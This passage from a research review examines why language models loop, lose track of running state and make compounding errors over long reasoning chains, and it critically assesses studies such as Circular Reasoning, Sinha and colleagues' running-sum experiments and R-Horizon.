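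Later studies partly replicate the pattern. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* examined failed AIME 2025 traces from three distilled Qwen models and counted those in which the model kept restarting from a step it had already rejected.

| Distilled Qwen model | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 83% | 48% |
| 7B | 52% | 38% |
| 14B | 44% | 28% |

Larger models again looped less, and random sampling again reduced looping. These rates cover only failed traces and use a broader definition of a loop, so they aren't comparable with those of Pipis and colleagues. Under that definition, much looping remains with random sampling, as we would expect if randomness breaks up exact repetition more easily than it corrects a mistaken line of reasoning.

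A model can remain stuck on a hard step even after it stops repeating itself exactly. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) altered the internals of several models to suppress loops. On difficult factual questions, two models with 26 and 31 billion parameters often corrected themselves endlessly instead. The larger one spent thousands of tokens on the title of a single television episode and even wrote "I am looping". Some of these runs settled into a fixed phrase. Others kept rewording their corrections until the limit, so a count of repeated sequences would have missed them. The models apparently lacked the fact they needed, and suppressing repetition could not supply it.

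Loops also remain a practical problem for developers. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of six Arabic-centred models, reports that low temperatures make loops more frequent. All six models, which range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, received extra training against looping.

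## Measurements inside the model before and during a loop

Researchers can detect a loop by counting repeated text, but this doesn't show what changed inside the model beforehand. With open models, they can also record the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at every layer of the network. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences did this for reasoning models in *Circular Reasoning* (January 2026).

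### LoopBench

The team first needed many examples of loops, so it built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems with 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Towers of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning on a grid and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. GPT-5 wrote the problems, and the instructions required each model to write out every step.

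The team counted a numerical loop when a repeating string of digits exceeded 500 tokens, and a statement loop when a group of sentences kept recurring. The table shows selected results, with open models run at a temperature of 0.6 and Claude at its default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
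| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off | 6.7% | 0.0% | 6.7% |

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe the leading models of late 2026. The rates also come from tasks chosen because they cause loops. At the same settings, no model looped on more than 10% of AIME 2025 problems.

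Statement loops are closely tied to reasoning. The team tested six commercial models with thinking on and off, and all six had more statement loops with it on, although the rates were low. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had the largest rise, from 1.4% to 4.9%. Numerical loops became slightly rarer in five of the six. In the paper's table, only four of the eight results for commercial models other than Gemini and Claude are above 15% for numerical loops, so the paper's summary overstates the problem when it puts most of these models above that level.

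Some of the problems are also flawed. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a model that correctly writes out the 700 zeros, one digit per token, would be counted as looping. A sample path-planning problem has no solution, because each move changes the sum of the coordinates by one, the path must take that sum from 0 to 36, and every point in between whose sum is divisible by 3 is blocked.

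### From an impasse to exact repetition

The team studied R1-Distill-Qwen 14B and Qwen3 8B most closely. Statement loops typically began at an impasse, where the model had found no way to solve the problem but kept writing. Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" then became unusually frequent. These words tend to appear where the next token is hard to predict, which researchers measure by entropy:

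*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the probabilities *p* of all possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 99% and a single rival has the rest, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

The team compared 50 looping traces with 50 that did not loop. Both the number of these high-entropy words and the attention they received peaked just before exact repetition began.

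Semantic circling also came before exact repetition. To detect it, the team averaged the final-layer hidden states over each sentence and sorted the sentences of a trace into 200 clusters. Before a loop, the trace began to cycle through the same few clusters while the wording still varied. For example, one cluster contained both "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem".

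Once the wording itself repeated, entropy fell towards zero. The team also compared the hidden states of the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, from one cycle to the next. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, rose to nearly 1, and the distance between them fell almost to zero.

This last result is expected, because the same token after nearly the same text should produce nearly the same hidden state. The earlier signs are more informative, but they don't establish what causes a loop. A problem the model can't solve could produce both the surge of "Wait" and the loop, without one leading to the other. The paper calls the extra attention to these words a key driver of statement loops, but the team did not test whether suppressing the words, or the attention to them, reduced loops.

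Numerical loops start differently. They tend to arise when a correct calculation produces a repeating string, such as a long run of zeros, which soon dominates the recent text. The model then continues the pattern. Models without reasoning training do this too.

### Where attention goes during a loop

In both models, most of the attention weight went to the first few tokens and the most recent 128, so a graph of weight against position is V-shaped. The peak at the start is a known feature of language models called an attention sink. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, describe it as crucial for fluent text.

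The attention peak on the most recent tokens can help sustain a loop. If the repeated sentence has 20 tokens, about six copies fill the most recent 128 positions. Most of the attention that doesn't go to the sink then falls on those copies, leaving little for the original question or earlier progress. The team found that attention to the repeated text rose as the loop continued.

The V shape can't be what starts a loop, because it also appears in normal text. The team didn't test whether it keeps a loop going, which would require reducing the attention to recent copies and checking whether the loop stops. They intervened only on the text, by inserting a sentence telling the model to conclude.

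### Predicting a loop before it starts

If hidden states change before the text repeats, software could warn of a loop early enough to intervene. A simple linear classifier trained to distinguish hidden states inside a statement loop from those in normal reasoning was more than 99% accurate. This task is easier because a program that only compares sentences can also detect exact repetition. The harder test was to predict a loop in advance by applying the classifier to each new sentence.

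For sentence *i*, the classifier gives a score *x*ᵢ, which is higher when the hidden state looks more like a loop. A cumulative-sum detector adds up the scores that exceed a reference level *r*, the average score in normal traces:

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*).

The alarm goes off when *S* stays above a threshold *h* for several sentences in a row. Suppose *r* is −1, *h* is 12 and *S* must stay above *h* for four sentences. If the score rises to +1 and stays there, *S* grows by 2 per sentence, passes 12 at the seventh sentence and triggers the alarm at the tenth. A single odd sentence adds too little to trigger the alarm, and *S* soon falls back to zero.

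The team tested eight models on LoopBench with greedy decoding, using roughly equal numbers of looping and normal traces. Depending on the model, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before they began and raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces. Its correct warnings came, on average, 37 to 51 sentences (about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) before exact repetition. Flagging a trace at the first high value of *S* caught more loops, 72% to 86%, but raised the false alarm rate to 40% to 62%.

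The false alarm rate, which the paper describes as low, would be a serious problem in practice. R1-Distill-Qwen 7B had statement loops on 6% of a sample of graduate-level questions. At the detection rates measured for this model, 1,000 such questions would produce about 44 correct alarms and 226 false ones, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. Some early detections may also be luck, since an alarm that often goes off on normal traces will sometimes go off before a loop by chance.

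The high rate is surprising, too, because the team set each threshold at least 20% above the highest total reached in a set of normal traces. If the test traces had resembled that set, false alarms should have been rare. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as counting how often the model writes "Wait", so it is unclear how much information the hidden states add to the text.

### Induction heads and other parts that copy

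Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that produce repetition. Each attention layer contains many attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of them, called induction heads, continue patterns from earlier in the context.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, explains induction heads with the sequence A B C A B. A head in an earlier layer first adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of C records that B came before it. At the second B, the induction head uses this information to find C's position and raises the probability of C. Researchers switched off induction heads in small attention-only models and confirmed that these models need them to use patterns in the context. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

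Induction heads are an obvious possible cause of loops, since every repeated sentence gives them another pattern to continue. *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argued that these heads come to dominate the output, but the paper was withdrawn on 2 December 2025, so the theory lacks reliable support. It reported that models asked to repeat a token a set number of times, up to 512, mostly repeated it too many times. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey from March 2026, still presents the theory as an explanation.

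Loops may also depend on neurons outside the attention heads. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the layers containing these neurons with the layers containing induction heads. In Gemma-2B the layers partly overlapped, but the largest group of induction heads was in layer 14 of 18 and the largest group of repetition neurons was in layer 18. In Pythia and LLaMA the layers did not match strongly. The survey cites a causal analysis, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), as evidence that the neurons often amplify copying signals from induction heads. Both findings can be true if the heads and neurons work together in some models and separately in others.

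The same repeated text can have different causes within one model. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the openings of 16,000 sentences and used greedy decoding, which led to repetition in 82% of cases. They then prompted the models with two copies of each repeated passage, without the original opening. The models produced the same loop in both conditions, but they assigned it high probability from the first cycle after the original opening, while after the copies alone the probability started low and rose quickly.

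The attention heads' contributions also differed between the two cases. Two heads contributed to repetition in both, but after a natural opening many others also contributed a little. After the bare copies, most heads contributed almost nothing and a few contributed to leaving the loop. Mahaut and Franzon measured these contributions from the heads' outputs without switching any heads off, so the results are correlational. The results suggest that a remedy aimed at a few heads might stop one kind of loop but not another.

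Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, did intervene. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active features, each of which often corresponds to a recognizable topic or pattern. To strengthen a feature, they added a multiple of its direction to the hidden state:

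new state = old state + *λ* × feature direction.

Researchers looked for features that made the output repetitive when strengthened, then strengthened or weakened those features in three models. On questions that ask for lists, Llama 3.1 8B had a repetition score of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Strengthening the repetition features in one layer raised it to 0.62, while strengthening the same number of random features gave 0.29. Weakening the repetition features reduced it to 0.19.

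The increase is partly circular evidence, because Yao and colleagues chose the features for having this effect. The decrease is better evidence, since it shows that the features contribute to repetition that occurs without intervention. The decrease was much smaller on ordinary questions, where there was less repetition to remove. The test used short answers from models without reasoning training, so it doesn't show that the same features cause loops in long traces.

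These studies locate repetition in the trained network, whereas Li, Lan and colleagues traced it to the training text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compared models trained on the same text. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and decoded greedily, seeing only the last two tokens at each step. With Pythia-160M, 43% of the runs ended in one token repeated forever, compared with 5% for the similarly sized GPT-Neo-125M. Each family kept its pattern across a wide range of sizes.

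Training text and model size therefore don't fully determine this behaviour. However, the families also differ in details such as training schedule. The effect disappeared in most of the models tested with a 16-token window, so it is weak evidence about traces with thousands of tokens of context.

### Does looping depend on model size?

Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models loop more than larger ones in the same family, and that distilled students loop more than their teachers. *Circular Reasoning* reports no significant link between looping and either size or distillation, and concludes that looping comes from how models generate text rather than from limited capacity. The two studies tested several of the same models, but in different ways.

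| | Pipis and colleagues | *Circular Reasoning* |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Contest mathematics | Long arithmetic and recursive puzzles |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | 0.1, 0.6 and 1 for open models |
| Penalty on repeated tokens | None | 1.1 for open models |
| Definition of a loop | The same 30 tokens at least 20 times | More than 500 tokens of repeating digits, or recurring sentences |

The penalty makes tokens less probable once they have appeared, so it may prevent some loops. But the disagreement doesn't depend on the penalty, because the LoopBench results themselves show an effect of size. In the distilled Qwen family, the total falls from 62% to 56% to 50% as the models grow. It also falls from 92% to 76% to 67% at a temperature of 0.1, and from 19% to 15% to 14% at a temperature of 1.

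In the Qwen3 family, the total loop rate hardly changes with size because statement loops fall from 10.4% in the smallest model to 4.3% in the largest, while numerical loops rise from 18.9% to 26.4%. Larger models may be more likely to write out hundreds of digits as instructed, which gives them more chances to loop and more chances to have a correct run of zeros flagged as a loop. Pipis and colleagues would not have seen the rise in numerical loops because they used contest problems, which don't require such long answers. Statement loops are closer to what they measured, and the two studies largely agree on those.

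The evidence against a link between distillation and looping is weaker still. *Circular Reasoning* cites R1-0528-Qwen3 8B, a distilled model that looped about half as often as the ordinary Qwen3 8B. This shows that a distilled model doesn't have to loop often. But Pipis and colleagues compared a student with the teacher whose traces it had learned from, and a student can loop less than other models of its size and still loop more than its teacher.

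## Controlled experiments: keeping track of a running state

A lost intermediate result is harder to spot in the text than a loop, because a calculation that continues from a wrong number looks much like one that continues from the right number. To catch such errors, researchers use tasks in which a program can compute the correct value after every step. These tasks also let them measure whether errors become more likely as the text gets longer.

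### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues (released in September 2025 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) designed a task to isolate errors in execution from gaps in knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs, and the user provides the plan by naming the next word.

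Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy, which is step accuracy measured over a whole turn, measures only whether the latest update was right. If the model replies 67 instead of the correct 57 and the next word is worth 10, a reply of 77 counts as a correct update.

The first experiment tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all answering without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, although both started with about the same accuracy.

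The models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. When they had to add a given number to a running total, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the number up. A small part of the failures were unrelated to the running total, because around a tenth of samples broke the required answer format, which counted as an error.

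### Length or the model's own mistakes?

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation or the model's accumulating mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Because the length stayed the same, any further loss of accuracy as the share of wrong replies rose had to come from self-conditioning.

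Both effects appeared. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but the drop was smaller in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But these three models became steadily less accurate as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. Scale therefore removed the effect of length, at least over 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

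This is strong causal evidence, although artificial errors may differ from those a model makes on its own. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning comes from a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation will follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake, just as it will follow a record of correct sums with a correct one.

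If so, hiding the mistakes should help, and it did. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the software kept only the most recent turns, and keeping fewer turns helped more. This works because each new total depends only on the previous total and the new word. A model can't discard its history so easily when it is writing a proof that relies on a result from 10,000 tokens earlier. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that a model is more reliable in a short context than in a long one, and uses the model's behaviour in short contexts to train it to handle long tasks.

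Asking models to recheck their work helped less. Gemma 3 models improved in the early turns, but the extra text used up their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Self-conditioning may also occur outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of AI agents and judged that about 20% resembled self-conditioning on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These are rough estimates, because an agent that repeats a failed action may be copying its own mistake or may not know what else to try.

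### Does reasoning remove self-conditioning?

Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply in the history was wrong.

However, the software had removed the reasoning from earlier turns, as it normally does for these models, so the history contained only the user's words and a list of wrong totals. Each turn's new reasoning trace did not refer to those totals, so the models presumably added up the numbers again from the user's words. The experiment shows that a reasoning model can ignore wrong answers it doesn't need. But within one unbroken trace, the earlier steps remain in view and the later steps build on them.

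In another test that did keep the earlier reasoning, the researchers prompted Gemma 3 models to reason step by step and filled the history with program-written reasoning that contained errors. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. But the Gemma models had also not received the reinforcement learning that taught the Qwen3 models to reason, so either the kept reasoning or the lack of this training could explain why only the Gemma models were affected. It is also hard to write faulty reasoning that looks like a model's own.

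*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts faulty reasoning into reasoning models' traces and lets the models continue from there. The models often still gave the right final answer. Some may have detected the error, while others may have ignored the faulty text and started again from the question.

Reasoning models can evidently recover from a mistake within a trace, but they do better without it. When Feng and colleagues cut a failed attempt out of a trace, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b reached the right answer more often. Both experiments score only the final answer, so they can't show whether a mistake makes further mistakes more likely, which is what self-conditioning means.

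### How many steps fit into one answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave each model the whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, which is built on DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. The table gives the results for four commercial reasoning models, along with the constant error rate per step that would produce each result.

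| Model | Steps at 80% success | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The researchers ran only 20 to 50 trials per model because of the cost, so small differences mean little. The error rates count only mistakes that remain at the end, since a model can check its work or split the list into blocks. Addition is a favourable case because a network can in principle add many numbers in parallel. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are believed to require more sequential work. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but they could multiply many more with it.

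All of these models date from 2025 and have since been replaced. *ExeWorldBench* (late 2026) tests newer models on a different kind of task, building working three-dimensional worlds in code. As the number of execution stages rose to 13, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Claude Fable 5.1 (running in the coding tool Claude Code) fell to about a fifth of their short-sequence level. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Newer models therefore still do worse on longer chains of dependent stages, but this doesn't show that their error rate rises. If the score behaved like a success rate, a constant error rate of 15% per stage would reduce it to a fifth over ten additional stages.

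### A counter that holds until something interrupts it

The running sum measures several abilities with one number. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored these abilities separately, using a ledger of 400 records. For each record, Qwen3-8B had to write the number of records so far, copy a four-character code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The model answered without reasoning, and its replies stayed in the history. Serval ran 20 ledgers on each of two machines.

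The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. On the first machine, the error rate for processing the current record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step throughout the run, though the data don't rule out a rise to as much as about double after step 200. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. On the first machine, its chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

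The task became harder during the run, even though the instructions for each step stayed the same, so this rise doesn't mean that the model became worse at the same task. When the original record was 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The additional errors came from duplicates of much older records, which can occur only late in the run, and from false alarms. The model wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate once in 3,860 cases in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 cases in the second, when it had many more codes to confuse with the new one.

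This rise doesn't seem to require self-conditioning. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, the error rate still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, although five errors are too few to estimate the later rate precisely.

The counter's perfect record depended on the model's previous line. In a follow-up, the software added 10 to one of the model's counter values after about 100 steps. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong value and was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Measured by turn accuracy, it made no new mistakes, because it kept adding one correctly. An error can therefore persist without self-conditioning, which would have appeared as additional miscounts.

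When the software inserted a block of unrelated prose and fake codes before each record, the counter failed in every run on both machines. On one machine, 63% of all lines then had a wrong count. Processing of the current record did not clearly change. A list of the codes seen so far reduced duplicate errors but also broke the counter in every run.

Serval then tested whether reminders could protect the counter, using 20 runs of 200 steps for each condition.

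| Text added before each record | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| None (earlier runs) | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral filler | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block and one correct reminder after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| Irrelevant block and a correct reminder every time | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The filler was as long as the reminder, so the reminder did not work simply by adding text between the block and the record. A single reminder was unreliable. In 5 of the 15 runs that needed it, the counter never returned to the right value, and of the 8 runs that recovered for at least five steps, 4 went wrong again afterward. The software always had access to the true count, which a model working alone does not.

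The counter held where the running sum failed, which is consistent with the counter being the easier task. A counter only has to add one, and a model can do that by continuing an obvious pattern. The running sum needs a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn. The counter's reliability still varied between models. It failed in 14 of 20 runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in none with the 14-billion model and in 2 with the 32-billion model.

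### The "deterministic horizon"

Guo and colleagues studied models that write out their working in a single answer, which is closer to a reasoning trace. They call the depth at which accuracy falls to 50% the "deterministic horizon", because their tasks have only one correct state after each step. In their puzzles, the model reorders up to 16 items by swapping neighbours, and writes out the new order after each swap. GPT-4o solved 87.5% of puzzles that needed at most 10 swaps, 43.0% of those needing 21 to 30, and 6.6% of those needing more than 50.

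Deeper puzzles also take more searching, but longer versions of two other tasks in the paper do not. In one, the model follows fixed rules through a sequence of states, and in the other it evaluates a circuit layer by layer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50% at 21 and 23 steps on these two tasks, compared with 22 on the swapping puzzles. Search is therefore not the only reason for the early failures. But the researchers tested for a rising error rate only on the swapping puzzles, so the similar step counts don't show that the rate rises on the other tasks.

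Errors also clustered within the traces, with an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. This looks like self-conditioning, but differences between traces could produce the same pattern. If a fifth of the steps came from traces with a constant error rate of 11.8%, and the rest from traces with a constant rate of 1.1%, the overall figures would be the same even if no error affected the next step. Only an intervention, such as rewriting the history in the running-sum experiment, can distinguish these explanations.

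To find out how the traces went wrong, the researchers classified 2,847 failures from twelve models on eight tasks. The table shows how common each type of failure was at different depths.

| Type of failure | Up to 10 steps | 21 to 30 steps | More than 40 steps | All depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaces an item in the state | 42% | 35% | 31% | 35% |
| Carries out an operation wrongly | 31% | 26% | 24% | 27% |
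| Declares success too early | 18% | 21% | 23% | 21% |
| Returns to earlier states | 5% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Writes a state that can't exist | 4% | 6% | 8% | 6% |

Most failures began with an ordinary slip in one state or operation. In one trace, the model made a swap but wrote two items of the resulting row in the wrong order, then continued from that faulty row. Circling accounted for a larger share of failed traces as depth increased. In one case, the model alternated between the same two arrangements from step 15 onward. The shares of state and operation slips fell with depth, but this doesn't mean they became rarer, because failures became much more common overall.

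The reported sample size, however, is hard to reconcile with other details in the paper. The researchers say they drew up to 30 failures from each of 96 combinations of model and task and then excluded 33 unusable traces. Since the remaining 2,847 plus those 33 equals 96 times 30, every combination must have supplied all 30. Yet they also say that some tasks had no puzzles at the greatest depths, which would have reduced their quota, and that only four models were tested on the three real-world tasks. Until this is explained, the percentages are best treated as a rough guide.

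### Is attention the bottleneck?

Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to a limit in attention. They first derive an upper bound on how much information about the state one attention layer can read. With *H* attention heads, a context of *L* tokens and *d* numbers per head, the bound in bits is proportional to

*H* × log₂(*L*) × √*d*.

For a model with 96 heads, a context of 128,000 tokens and 128 numbers per head, this gives about 18,400 bits. Identifying one arrangement of 16 items takes 44 bits, so the capacity is more than 400 times what the task requires. The researchers accept that capacity can't be the limiting factor. They propose instead that attention spreads too thinly as the text grows, but they have not derived this from the bound.

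Their measurements support the proposal only weakly. In five open models, attention was more spread out where accuracy was lower, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. Both quantities change with position in the trace, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Cutting the context window of Llama 3.3 70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 barely changed the horizon, but this model's answers averaged only about 1,400 tokens, so nearly everything still fit in the smaller window.

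The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 perfect solutions. This raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on puzzles of up to 10 swaps but by only 0.9 points on those that needed more than 20. The researchers interpret this gap as a sign of an architectural ceiling. Exposure bias could also explain it, because perfect solutions contain no mistakes and so gave the model no chance to learn to recover from its own. An experiment with one small model and 5,000 examples isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

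The length of the answers also limits what the study can show. Each answer was capped at 8,192 visible tokens, and the researchers did not record how often each model reached the cap, so some failures on the deepest puzzles may be unfinished answers. The cap probably didn't affect most answers, since the visible text averaged between about 1,400 and 3,200 tokens in the models for which they report it. Models such as o3 also reasoned in hidden text that did not count towards the cap and that the researchers could not inspect. The measured horizon of 19 to 31 steps therefore applies to fairly short written solutions, and the study provides little evidence about how state tracking changes over tens of thousands of tokens.

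### A chain of 128 clean steps

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, seem to reach the opposite result. They gave 16 open models a chain of rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", with random labels, and asked whether the last item was true. At 128 steps, 11 models answered every valid trial correctly, three scored 95%, and the other two scored 85% and 70%. If success required following every step, 95% accuracy would imply about one error per 2,500 steps.

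A model could pass this test without following the chains, because the right answer was always "True". A program that always answered "True" would have scored 100%. It would also have scored 100% in a second test, which added up to 128 irrelevant rules to a four-step chain, and 0% in a third, which added a statement contradicting the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Gemma 3 27B got these same three scores. It may have followed the chains, but the scores don't show whether it did.

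Seven of the models were ordinary instruction-tuned models with at most 128 tokens for their answers. They could not have written out 128 steps, so their perfect scores are not evidence about long output. The nine reasoning models had caps of 6,144 or 8,192 tokens, and Islam and colleagues excluded trials that reached the cap. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring logic, but it removes the traces in which a model might have rambled or looped. One reasoning model had only three valid trials left at 128 steps.

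All but one of the models did worse on the contradiction test than on the 128-step chain, even though the contradiction test's chain had only five steps. The instruction-tuned models almost never answered "Indeterminate", while the reasoning models did so in 7.5% to 72.5% of valid trials at the first setting. The models had no instructions for handling contradictory rules, so some may have noticed the conflict and still answered "True". The benchmark shows that a long chain need not cause errors when the next rule is easy to find and the model has no changing value to carry forward, but it can't provide an error rate per step.

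### When the error rate rises

In models that answer without reasoning, the error rate per step can rise. Mistakes in the history raise it even in very large models, and length alone raises it in smaller ones. It also rises when each new step has to be compared with a growing store of earlier items. But it does not always rise. Serval's counter stayed correct for 400 steps as long as nothing came between the model's last correct line and its next one, and the model's processing of new records showed no clear decline.

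It is less certain whether a reasoning model's error rate rises within one unbroken trace. Results on the swapping puzzles are consistent with a rise, but the researchers inferred it from final accuracy, and most of the traces were short. GPT-5 had an 80% chance of getting through 2,176 steps of the running sum, so its uncorrected errors averaged about 1 in 9,800 steps, even if most of them came near the end. This limits how large any rise can have been on that task. Harder steps or irrelevant text could lead to a much higher error rate.

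A direct test would be to insert a wrong total halfway through a long sum in a reasoning model's trace, then check each later addition against the total the model was using. If the additions became less accurate than in an untouched trace of the same length, self-conditioning would be occurring within the trace as well as between turns. If they stayed accurate but the total remained wrong, the main problem would be that the model did not notice the original error.

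## Benchmarks that make the required reasoning longer

Running totals and counters are easy to check, but they are much simpler than the problems people give to reasoning models. To test longer reasoning on harder problems, researchers increase the number of interdependent steps, using steps that a model can usually do. They set the number of steps themselves because models also write more when a problem is hard. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests finding the best explanation for given facts, reports that GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on short inputs was 78.5% with two reasoning steps and 53.1% with eight. It describes this only as an association.

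### The accuracy to expect from single steps

Suppose a model solves each of five problems 90% of the time when it gets them separately. If linking them changes nothing, it should get all five right in 0.9⁵ = 59% of attempts. If it gets all five right in only 35% of attempts, the 24-point shortfall from 59% needs a further explanation. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) call this shortfall the compositionality gap, a term from earlier research.

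When the problems differ in difficulty, the expected accuracy is the product of their separate success rates, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. Raising the average success rate to the *n*th power gives a slightly different figure. If a model always solves one problem and solves another half the time, it should solve both 50% of the time, but squaring the average of 75% gives 56%.

A gap could arise because the later problems come after a long stretch of text, because the links between problems add work, or because the model has to divide one answer among several problems.

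### Contest problems in a chain

*R-Horizon* (2025) links existing mathematics problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem. In one chain, the first answer is 809. The second problem, about a woman's morning walk, originally gave the time as 4 hours, and the linked version gives it as the first answer minus 805. A model that has found 809 needs one subtraction to recover the original problem. The model must solve the whole chain in a single response, usually capped at 64,000 tokens, and gets credit only if every answer is right.

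The researchers tested 25 models. The expected figures below are approximate, because they come from each model's average accuracy on single problems.

| Model and problem set | One problem | Chain length | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
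| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

Most of these gaps are large, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking did almost as well as expected on the 2024 problems, so linking alone doesn't necessarily do much harm. Memorization may explain part of the difference between the two years. Distilled Qwen models sometimes solved the last problem in a chain without the number they needed from an earlier one, which they had gotten wrong. The researchers suspect that the original problems were in the training data. Each AIME set also had only 30 chains, built from 28 problems, so a few unusually hard combinations could shift the result.

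Most errors occurred within individual problems, and few in the arithmetic linking them. Models also often stopped after answering only some of the problems. In one trace, a 7-billion-parameter model reached the correct answer to one problem, 809, in 3,154 tokens. It then restated the walking problem without the 4-hour condition, concluded that it could not compute the answer and wrote "I think I've spent too much time".

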